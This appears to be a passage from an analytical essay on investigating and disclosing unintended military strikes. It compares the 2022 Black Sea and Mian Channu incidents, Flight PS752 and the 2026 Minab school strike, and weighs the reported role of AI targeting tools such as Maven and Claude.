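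The Pentagon's AI office has a milder version of the problem, since it both promotes AI and oversees it. In August 2025 it also stopped reporting to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the official in charge of research and engineering.

Auditors should therefore answer to someone outside the chain they are checking, choose their own samples and report to the legislature without asking permission. The audited command shouldn't control their budget. Their software should also be independent of the systems they audit. The protection centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, which is understandable with nine staff. But if an auditor's assistant runs on the same model as the targeting system, it may repeat that system's mistakes and mark them as correct.

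The hardest problem is that staff learn to satisfy whatever auditors measure. If approvals under 20 seconds trigger a review, crews will soon learn to wait 21 seconds. If auditors want to see refusals, operators can refuse a few recommendations that don't matter. Auditors can sometimes spot this, for example when approvals suddenly cluster just above the limit. They should keep the limits private, change the measures from time to time, and compare them with results from planted errors, which are harder to fake. Commanders also shouldn't tie promotions to the figures.

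Officers who expect an audit may move their real discussions to the telephone and leave a tidy record. The best protection is probably for auditors to reconstruct each sampled decision, then interview a few of the people involved in private and ask what the record left out. Interviewees need a firm promise that nobody will punish them for answering honestly.

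## Investigating an incident and informing the other side

Suppose Anna Hale, the defence minister in the radar case, has refused to approve the attack, but at 09:19 a missile hits the radar anyway. Her government has to find out what happened, which may take months. It also has to tell the government that owns the radar something useful before that government decides how to respond, which may be within the hour.

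### Seven steps after an unintended strike

1. Commander Osei recalls the other 11 aircraft, and Rear Admiral Brandt halts every unit that relies on the same software, target database or standing order.
2. An officer from outside the squadron copies the logs, screens and radio recordings before anyone repairs or updates anything.
3. Hale's ministry tells the other state what it knows, what it doesn't know and what it has stopped.
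4. Investigators from another command rebuild the chain. They work out who could have permitted or prevented the launch, and what each person saw.
5. They separate the mistakes of individuals from the faults of the system.
6. The ministry publishes the findings, leaving out only what would help an enemy.
7. Commanders or courts punish the people at fault, and a named person repairs the system.

The message to the other state should go out before the cause of the strike is known. It might state that a missile from one of the ministry's aircraft hit the radar at 09:19, that the minister had not approved the strike, that the other aircraft are flying home, and that a named official will call again at 11:00. The other state can use its remaining sensors to check whether the aircraft have turned round. The message shouldn't guess at the cause, because if the guess is wrong, correcting it later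 will make the first message look like a lie.

For the fifth step, investigators can borrow the "substitution test" from aviation safety and ask whether someone else with the same training, information and time would probably have done the same thing. If Lieutenant Novak's screen wrongly showed that Hale had approved the attack, most operators would have launched, and the fault lies with whoever kept the approval records. If it showed her refusal and he launched anyway, the fault is mostly his. But the test can excuse too much in a squadron where everyone ignores warnings, because a substitute would ignore them too. Investigators therefore have to repeat the test for each more senior person who tolerated the habit.

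Witnesses also speak less freely if their answers could be used to convict them. Civil aviation therefore keeps safety investigations, which are meant to prevent future accidents, separate from prosecutions. Armed forces can do the same, provided that the safety inquiry isn't used to hide evidence.

### An ambiguous order over the Black Sea

On 29 September 2022, two Russian Su-27 fighters shadowed an unarmed British RC-135 surveillance aircraft in international airspace over the Black Sea. One of them released a missile near it. Britain suspended the patrols and wrote to Russia's defence minister. Russia replied on 10 October that its investigation had found a technical malfunction. Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, told Parliament about the incident on 20 October. He accepted the Russian explanation and said the patrols had resumed with fighter escorts.

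In September 2023 the BBC published a very different account, citing three Western defence sources who knew about intercepted Russian communications. A ground controller had reportedly told the pilots something like "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to fire and launched a missile, which missed. The other pilot swore at him, but the first pilot then released a second missile, which fell from the wing.

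If that account is right, the pilot shares the fault with whoever let controllers use a phrase that could mean either "you can see it" or "you may fire". Reserving one word for permission would be an easy fix. The other pilot apparently understood the mistake at once, but he could only object.

Russia has not publicly named the pilots or the controller. The British government may also have known more than it told Parliament, and it had decent reasons for keeping quiet. Publishing the intercepts would have shown Moscow which communications Britain could monitor. An open accusation that a Russian pilot had tried to shoot down a NATO aircraft would have been hard to leave unanswered.

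### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day, and on 11 March India admitted that it had fired the missile by accident. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something seemed wrong. It also reported that Indian air force staff had carried out the first of the seven steps by shutting down missile systems to prevent further launches.

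India initially blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, after an internal inquiry, it announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. India assigned responsibility within six months, which is unusually fast for such a case. But it had refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation, and Pakistan rejected the outcome as inadequate.

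The announcement gave almost no detail about what the officers had done. More emerged because one of them, an engineer, challenged his dismissal in court and argued that he had been trained only for maintenance. In 2024 the air force told the court that the crew had known the live missiles were still connected to the launch circuit and had failed to stop their commander from launching. Given the engineer's defence, an inquiry should have stated publicly who decided that someone with his training belonged in that crew.

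### Iran and Flight PS752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared its air defences for a counter-attack. A few hours later, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

Iranian officials spent three days blaming a technical fault in the aircraft and dismissing foreign evidence of a missile. On 11 January the government admitted that its forces had shot the plane down. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, accepted responsibility on television and said the operator had ten seconds to decide. He also said he had told his superiors about the likely cause on the first day. Hajizadeh kept his post until an Israeli strike killed him in 2025.

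Iran's final accident report, in March 2021, described faults of both kinds. The crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be flying towards Tehran. The operator reported the target, got no answer and fired without the permission his orders required. Many crews would have misread that display, but the operator himself decided to fire without an answer. The report gave far less explanation of why the authorities had let civilian aircraft keep flying despite the danger that night.

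In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten unnamed people and gave the unit's commander the longest sentence, ten years. By then Iran had lost most of its credibility. Workers had cleared the crash site with heavy machinery within days, and the flight recorders did not reach a foreign laboratory for six months. A Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shoot-down, but an Ontario judge ruled that it was deliberate, in a case that Iran didn't contest.

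### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once belonged to it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016, a change visible in commercial satellite images.

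Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. In April a local prosecutor lowered an earlier official total of 168 to 156, including a fetus. Other reports put the toll as high as about 175. The blasts left many bodies hard to identify, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

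American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System and a linked data platform had made this possible and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) doesn't mention Minab.

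Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Palantir, an American software company, built the present system, which combines intelligence and targeting work on one screen. Stanley said it had more than 50,000 users, from forward-deployed operators to the president. He also said it had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting across the Middle East from weeks to hours, so the "seconds" presumably refer to a smaller part of the job. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on the school.

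### Old intelligence and ignored warnings

Almost everyone agrees that the error began with old intelligence. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible because of a targeting mistake. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

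The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst had flagged the change years earlier, in 2019, but in a software tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. By the substitution test, the analyst is hard to blame, since a note from anyone else using the same tool would also have failed to reach the database.

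The case against senior commanders is stronger, if anonymous sources are right. The CNN journalist Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The Decoder adds that American doctrine has a separate, optional check on the accuracy of target intelligence, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

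These reports are consistent with the explanation that blames old intelligence, but they change who should answer for it. An officer who didn't know the data was old has much less to answer for than one who saw a warning and pressed on. If every commander pressed on despite warnings to keep up the pace, investigators also have to question whoever set it.

Just Security considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely, because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. The warnings CNN describes don't obviously change that, since they were about the age of the data. A court martial for dereliction of duty looks more realistic, if a prosecutor can show that checking the site was a particular person's job. The state can be at fault even if it was nobody's job. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible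 precautions.

The interval between the missiles may also matter. One teacher recalled that the second hit less than a minute after the first. Other accounts describe a principal moving children to a prayer room and telephoning parents before the second struck, which suggests a longer gap. Some sources count three missiles. If several minutes passed between impacts, investigators would have to ask whether anyone was watching and could have diverted the next missile, whereas a gap of less than a minute would have left hardly any time to consult anyone.

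### What AI did in Minab, and what people allege

The strongest claim about AI comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, staff used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it didn't. The officials also blamed staff cuts. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site. Erfan's headline is too strong, because the Pentagon has published no such finding and the officials gave overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

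Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, though adding a safeguard isn't an admission of guilt. If both accounts are accurate, some of the customer's staff thought the software was checking the data while Palantir thought the customer was, and apparently nobody had settled in writing who would check it.

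Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was reportedly running inside Maven. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source told The Independent that it helps staff get through intelligence reports faster and doesn't decide what to strike. Both accounts could be true, since software can suggest targets while a person decides which ones to strike.

| Claim about AI | Basis | How firm it is |
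|---|---|---|
| Forces used Maven to speed up targeting in the campaign | Stanley's testimony | Established |
| Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Press reports repeated by The Decoder | Reported, not officially confirmed |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch old data about the school | Officials cited by Bloomberg | Alleged |
| Maven carried the old label into the list of approved targets | A possibility that Just Security raises | Unknown |
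| AI mistook the school for a military site | Early public speculation | No public evidence; officials called an AI error unlikely |

Several commentators think the focus on AI lets people off too lightly. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a Semafor report in which former officials blamed human error. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that officials also called tragic. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), however, argues that software can be part of the cause without creating the error, because it can amplify existing failures.

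That reply seems right in general, but nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how far it applies here. The decision records would help, if they show what Maven displayed, whether a warning appeared and how long the approver looked at it. KTVZ reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". This may be accurate, but it leaves open whether the humans who made those decisions had checked anything.

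### More than nine months without an official account

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the Pentagon's routine damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. In public, a White House spokeswoman told CBS News that there were "no conclusions at this time". AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported on 9 March that President Trump had blamed Iran. The military then opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

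That general reportedly submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen's sources complained that leaders had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, a fuller intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. An American official said in defence that the formal investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. That explanation for the delay is plausible, because tracing such old mistakes takes time.

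It doesn't excuse Central Command for letting only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike while other commanders were still choosing targets in the same country. A short internal warning to recheck old entries would have taken almost no effort and needn't have named anyone.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the administration had neither accepted blame nor published findings. Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November.

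Congress has pressed for answers. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told a hearing in Washington on 16 September that human approval may not guarantee human control of AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike partly supports the witnesses. People approved it, but their approval did little to ensure human control if nobody had rechecked the site.

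The Senate committee's June version of the defence bill would have withheld 75% of Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over overdue reports, including the investigations of Minab and of three strikes in Yemen in 2025 (Military Times, 2026). It would have required "unredacted civilian harm investigations" (Associated Press, 2026). The compromise bill of 8 December also contains oversight measures for the Iran war, though they may differ from the June ones. *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) presents them as an attempt to rein Hegseth in. A report handed to a committee may still not be published, and Iran would learn nothing from a closed briefing.

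### The four cases compared

| | Black Sea, 2022 | Mian Channu, 2022 | PS752, 2020 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None | None | 176 | At least 157 |
| First official explanation | Malfunction, after 11 days | Malfunction, after 2 days | Fault in the airliner, same day; shoot-down admitted after 3 days | Trump blamed Iran within 10 days; no formal acceptance of blame |
| Who answered for it | Nobody in public | Three officers, dismissed after 5½ months | A general accepted blame and kept his post; ten unnamed people convicted after 3 years | Nobody in public |
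| What stayed hidden | The reported order and second missile | Details of the launch, until a court case | Decisions above the missile crew | The investigation, its author's name and Maven's exact role |

India, whose missile killed nobody, did best on speed and sanctions. Governments may find it easier to be candid when nobody has died, though Russia's missiles killed nobody either and Moscow named no one. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they aren't a fair sample because they exclude mistakes that both sides kept secret.

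### Crisis hotlines

The best-known crisis hotline links Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which important messages took hours to arrive. It has always carried written messages rather than phone calls.

Hotlines did little in these four cases. India and Pakistan have one between their armies' directors of military operations, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to explain the missile. The two countries' agreement to give notice of ballistic missile tests doesn't cover cruise missiles or accidents. Britain and Russia took 11 days to exchange letters. In January 2020 Washington and Tehran passed urgent messages through the Swiss embassy, which may have helped to limit the fighting but could not protect an airliner that Iran's own air defences had misidentified. After Minab, a line to Tehran would have had limited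 use, because the two countries were already at war and the president was blaming Iran.

The equipment usually works. Indian and Pakistani officers used the same line to agree to stop fighting in May 2025. In March 2022, there was probably no officer who knew what had happened, had permission to admit it and thought it was his job to call. In the radar case, Hale should name that person beforehand and approve a short message with blanks for the time, place and weapon. The duty officer could then send it within minutes, without waiting for lawyers to agree on an apology.

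A hotline message could be false, and a government planning a second strike could send one to buy time. The country that owns the radar would be wise to keep its forces alert during the call. Even so, the call would give its leaders a reason to wait, and Pakistan seems to have waited in 2022 even though it received no such call.

### Disowning an act credibly

A government's claim that a strike was an accident is weak evidence. Suppose the owner of a radar that was hit thinks there is a 30% chance that the strike was deliberate. If governments claim an accident after every real accident and after 95% of deliberate strikes, the claim lowers that estimate only to about 29%.

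An offer to let a neutral inspector read the logs and question the crew is much stronger evidence of an accident than a statement that a liar could make without risk. Suppose that 40% of governments would make the offer after a real accident, but only 2% after a deliberate strike. The offer would then lower the suspicion that the strike was deliberate from 30% to about 2%. A refusal would raise it only to about 41%, because most governments would refuse even after a real accident. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

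A clear chain of responsibility lets a government make such an offer. Hale can produce her written refusal, and a hash deposited with a neutral state that morning can prove nobody wrote it afterwards. The inspector can compare her refusal with Novak's screen and find where the two diverged. If the chain is unclear, even an honest government may have nothing to show, because it doesn't know who permitted the launch.

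Clear responsibility also helps the other side judge whether the same thing will happen again. If Osei had the power to recall the other aircraft and used it, the radar's owner can see that somebody is in control. Dismissals help less, because a guilty government can easily sacrifice a few junior officers. Pakistan suspected India of doing this in its inquiry.

Even a fairly full account may fail to persuade the other side. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Just Security cites the case as an earlier example of reliance on an outdated map. President Clinton apologised, an American envoy went to Beijing to explain the error, Washington paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined several others. China's government did not accept the explanation, but the dispute stayed diplomatic, and the apology and payments probably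 helped.

### Why governments blur responsibility

Governments often have practical reasons to keep the chain of responsibility vague. Naming a culprit can lead to lawsuits, and investigators may trace responsibility up to a minister. An honest report also reveals a force's weaknesses to an enemy. India may not have wanted Pakistan to learn how easily a crew could launch a live missile by mistake, and the Pentagon has an obvious interest in hiding which of its target files are ten years old.

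Some governments want to be able to act without being held responsible. If Hale's government wants the radar destroyed, an unclear chain of responsibility lets it benefit from the strike and call it an accident. That may work once, but if the government claims a second accident, the other side will stop believing the first claim, and it will be much harder to convince it that a real mistake was unintended.

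The strongest argument for vagueness is that it can help both sides step back. In 2022 London and Moscow could both blame a "malfunction", which accused nobody, and British patrols resumed within weeks. A public inquiry into a Russian pilot's intentions might have ended far worse. Governments can keep this benefit and still fix the fault if they stay vague in public but give the other side's military the details in private, such as which phrase was misunderstood and what has replaced it. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Russia did this. British crews returned to the Black Sea with no public assurance that Russian controllers had stopped using the phrase. They now had armed fighters beside them, so another ambiguous order could have started a larger clash.
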